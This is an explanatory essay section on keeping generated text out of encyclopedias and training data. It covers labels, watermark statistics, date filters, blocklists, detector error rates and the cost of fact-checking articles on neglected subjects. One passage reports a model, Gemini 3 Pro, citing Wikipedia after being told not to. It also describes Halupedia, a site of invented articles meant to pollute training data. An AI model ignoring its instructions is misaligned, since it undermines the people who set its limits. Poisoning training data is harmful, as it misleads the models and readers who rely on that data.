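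### Labels, watermarks and filters

A label on a generated article helps only as long as copies of the article keep it. A label can also mislead readers. Grokipedia, for example, marks articles as "Fact-checked by Grok", including the one in which Bill Adair found 32 errors about himself.

A watermark labels generated text by changing which words the model chooses. In one common design, a secret key marks about half of the vocabulary as preferred at each step, and the model chooses those words more often. Human text will contain about 50% preferred words. If generated text contains 60%, an article of 1,000 words is more than six standard deviations above what chance would produce. A passage of 100 words is only two above, and about 3% of human passages would reach that by chance. Paraphrase and translation weaken the signal, and anyone running an open model on their own computer can leave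 the watermark out. Even a perfect watermark identifies only the origin of a text, not its accuracy.

Developers can also keep only pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This excludes nearly all chatbot text, but also everything people have written since. Even an article about a man who died in 1858 could lose sources, because a filter that goes by upload dates would exclude an 1832 newspaper that a library scanned in 2025.

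Blocking known generators by web address is simple, but it misses copies on other sites. The block has to be enforced by software, because models can ignore instructions. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Gemini 3 Pro cited Wikipedia despite being told not to. Some sites are also meant to pollute training data. Halupedia, launched in 2026, consists entirely of invented articles and creates each one when somebody first clicks a link to it, so a program that follows links could generate new articles endlessly.

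A detector can catch some of the rest. Suppose that 1% of a million pages are generated, and a detector flags 80% of those and 1% of the human-written ones. Removing the flagged pages would eliminate 8,000 generated pages and 9,900 human-written ones, and leave 2,000 generated pages. This may be worthwhile for training data, since the developer loses only 1% of the human text. If Wikipedia used the same detector, most of the authors it flagged would be innocent, so editors have to judge each case.

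### Checked articles on neglected subjects

DiResta and Robertson don't object to a generated encyclopedia in principle. They find many of Grokipedia's articles thorough and well structured, and expect that an AI-assisted encyclopedia with human involvement could cover notable people and events more broadly and deeply. The case is strongest for people like Ardley, whom volunteers may never write about. WikiCrow's blind test on genes also showed that model-written articles can be good.

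But errors on neglected subjects are also the hardest to catch. The generated article may be the only page about Ardley that a research model finds, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiment a single document was often enough. Few readers would know that the bankrupt was a maltster. Wiki Education's staff also found that checking an article can take longer than writing one from scratch, which removes much of the reason for generating it.

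A museum that holds the original files is in a better position than most to check an article, especially a short one. At DeepFact's 25 minutes per claim, checking 15 claims would take about six hours. The museum could publish only those 15, each with the checker's name and a link to its source. Someone there would also have to respond to corrections for as long as the article stayed online.
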